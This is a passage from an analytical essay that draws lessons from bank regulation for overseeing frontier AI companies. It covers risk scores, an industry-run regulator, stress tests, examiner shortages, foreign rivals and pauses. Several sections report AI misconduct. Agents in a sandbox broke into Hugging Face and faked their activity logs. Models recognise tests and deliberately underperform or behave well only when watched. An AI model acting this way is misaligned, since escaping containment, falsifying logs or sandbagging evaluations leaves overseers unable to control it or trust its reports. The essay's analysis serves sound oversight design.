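Mehta focuses more on dangers that build up at several companies at once. In March 2023 many banks had the same weakness, and a plan for any one of them could not have calmed the others' depositors. AI companies may share software, training data and cloud providers, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's. Under Mehta's proposal, companies and outside researchers would report such findings to a government coordinator, which would pass them to teams with plans already prepared.

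Companies would also calculate three measures for each internal model. The first, a rough estimate of how much damage the model could do, is:

> effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.1 scores 8. If the company connects the model to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score rises to 40, and the company has to spend more on testing, audits and restrictions.

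The second measure counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with an ordinary user's access. The third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

The multiplication causes a problem when a company is wrong about reach. OpenAI presumably thought the models in its sandbox could reach almost nothing, which would have given them a score near zero just before they broke into Hugging Face. Mehta would set a minimum reach for powerful models, which helps, but the right minimum is a guess.

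Companies would also have reason to game the measures. Mehta notes that banks did this by choosing favorable assumptions when they calculated how risky their assets were. International rules now require a bank to use a figure that is at least 72.5 percent of the one from a standard method, even if the bank's own model gives a lower one. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring AI models for the same reason.

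The system would correct the supervisors' 2012 practice of looking at one firm at a time. It would do much less to make companies keep their promises, because it would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta also concedes that its measures are estimates based on other estimates and might give false assurance. Baradaran had the same worry about living wills.

### A regulator that the industry runs

Brokers in the United States answer to FINRA, a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a similar body for AI in April. Membership would be compulsory, so a careful company would not lose business to a careless American rival.

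The idea gained powerful supporters in July. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another, in which the new body would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a body whose design is meant to prevent the industry from taking control of it. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. The supervising agency could demand a rule from the body by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. The body would handle examinations and lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the agency would keep the power to impose large fines and suspensions.

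This would fix the competition problem within the United States, and the lighter penalties fit the lesson of Wells Fargo. It could also help with expertise, since a private body can pay its engineers what AI companies do. But companies would help write the assumptions they have to meet, which the banks' choices in 2012 suggest is risky. The independent board members would have to be willing to reject the industry's drafts.

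The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues from the history of securities regulation that the division of work between a private body and its supervising agency may not last. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on the lessons of financial crises, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but thinks they can't replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, has the opposite fear, that the White House would control the regulator, and prefers independent standards and audits. Thomas shares some of that fear because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

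The plan soon stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create the body. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The companies agreed to internal and external audits and board scrutiny, but the accord is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Unless the accord becomes binding, outsiders have no more power over a weak promise than they had before.

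### Why the 2009 stress tests were tough

Regulators may also avoid looking too hard for problems they can't solve. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for a Microsoft series, Judge explains why American regulators were willing to run tough stress tests on banks in early 2009, during the crisis. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, so the government could supply new capital to any bank that failed the test and couldn't raise the money elsewhere. Without that money, exposing a weak bank might have started a run on it.

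Regulators published the scenario, the basic method and each bank's results, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) recounts. The results helped restore confidence because people could believe both the bad news and the remedy.

An AI regulator that had prepared for the consequences would likewise find it easier to fail a model. Hospitals that use the model might need an older one ready to take over, and the company might need outside help with security. The reserve in the redesign also lets a reviewer order a pause without worrying that the company will go bankrupt.

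Judge's lesson would make regulators bolder but wouldn't give them an equivalent of the $700 billion. Money can restore a bank's capital but can't retrieve a stolen model. Mehta also points out that AI has no counterpart to the central bank that lends to banks in a panic. Officials therefore have less chance of repairing a mistake with AI than with banks, which strengthens the case for acting early.

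### Models that recognize tests

A bank's liquidity is an amount of money, but people have to infer a model's dangerous abilities from tests, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company or a password left in a convenient place. Mehta cites 2024 research showing that advanced models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognize, a behavior researchers call sandbagging.

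A model's ability to recognize tests can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10 percent of real situations. It recognizes half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, so testers see it break the rule 5 percent of the time. Its successor behaves no better in real situations but recognizes 90 percent of its tests, so testers see a rate of 1 percent. The company could mistakenly report a fivefold improvement.

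When a bank manipulates its figures, someone at the bank usually knows. But an AI company could follow its framework exactly, report its results honestly and still be wrong, and a review of whether it followed the framework would not reveal the error.

This seriously weakens the lesson about calculated triggers, because a precise threshold is little use if the model can adjust its test performance to land on either side of it. It strengthens the lesson from the 2024 bank reviews that outsiders should use tests the firm hasn't seen. It also supports treating an unclear result as a reason for more protection, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

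The best reply is to measure how the company uses its models as well as how they perform in tests. It is harder to hide that agents are using 75 percent of the research computers than to hide what a model can do. The agents in the Hugging Face attack faked some of their activity logs, so the usage figures should come from equipment that the company's agents can't alter.

An agreed number can also be useful even if it is partly arbitrary. Mengesha describes experimental games about climate change in which players had to collectively contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI companies may never agree on exactly where the danger begins, but they could agree to act at 75 percent.

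### Months instead of years

Bank regulators needed four years to produce detailed guidance, and their early reviews took about nine months on average. If an AI company released a new model every three months, a nine-month review would be three models out of date by the time it was finished. This weakens the lesson that plans improve through repeated rounds of filing and criticism, because there may be time for only a few rounds.

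ARI proposes a permanent team and a 30-day limit on testing. Thomas points out that FINRA can make minor rule changes immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Both approaches would be much faster than the bank reviews, but most of the delay in those reviews came from officials deciding what to do about their findings, which faster testing wouldn't fix.

The case for drills over long written plans also gets stronger as the time between models gets shorter. A list of dangerous virology questions may be useless in a year, but the ability to find and stop every copy of a model will be useful whatever the next model can do.

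### Too few examiners

The Federal Reserve had 144 people assessing living wills in 2015. ARI's fictional company is the twelfth to come under its system. A team of ten to twelve examiners for each company would take 120 to 144 people, plus the specialists who test the models. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, the examiners would cost up to $144 million a year. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, so the industry could afford it.

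Hiring them is harder. Thomas doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million. Mehta says the federal center that tests AI models has no power to demand incident reports. The vice president also made clear when the accord came out that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

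The staff shortage weakens any plan that needs officials to judge long, technical frameworks. In 2023, more than a quarter of the positions in a crucial FDIC branch were vacant, which suggests that even an established regulator can be unprepared. A small staff is a good reason to start with checks that need less expertise. For example, a few people could learn a lot by timing a company's attempt to stop its AI agents.

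### Rivals abroad

American regulators also required living wills from foreign banks with large American businesses, and an AI regulator could likewise set rules for foreign models sold in the United States. Thomas would forbid American cloud companies from offering a foreign model unless it had passed the same tests. This would protect a paused company's domestic sales fairly well, since business customers mostly use these cloud services. Individuals could still get around the ban.

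It would not stop a foreign company from training its next model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal describes as rivaling more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the model "concerning" and criticized America for "tying itself in knots", partly by seeking government approval of models. A long pause by every American company could let a less careful foreign company take the lead.

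This is the strongest reason to doubt that a national rule could support an indefinite pause. It doesn't rule out a shorter one, and it makes the reviewer's harsh assumptions more important, because a company that has planned for rivals to keep going is less likely to abandon its pause when they do. Mehta adds that bank capital rules spread without a world regulator. An international committee sets standards, and each country's supervisor applies them. That system required years of trust and reporting, which AI regulators don't yet have.

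### Stopping a company that is succeeding

By the time a bank's parent has to file for bankruptcy, its shareholders have already lost most of their money. An AI company would reach the trigger in its safety plan at perhaps the most valuable moment in its history, when it has a model that could speed up all its research. Its investors and employees would have strong reasons to continue, and its government might also want it to.

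A bank that ignores its trigger will eventually run out of cash, and then somebody has to act. Nothing similar forces an AI company to stop, so a good plan is less likely to be enough. This strengthens the case for giving the decision to someone whose wealth doesn't depend on it.

On the other hand, a pause is much easier to undo than a bankruptcy. Swiss officials couldn't try a bail-in of Credit Suisse for a week to see how markets reacted, but an AI regulator can order a short pause, learn from it and let the company resume. Officials who would never risk an irreversible step might be willing to order a short pause, especially if they had practised it every year.

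In a small example from June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic objected that the response was excessive, and the government later lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations, as Thomas recounts. Officials acted without a published standard, but they stopped two of a successful company's most advanced products and were able to reverse the decision. It is much less certain that they would pause its internal research, where a pause would matter most and the public would see the least.
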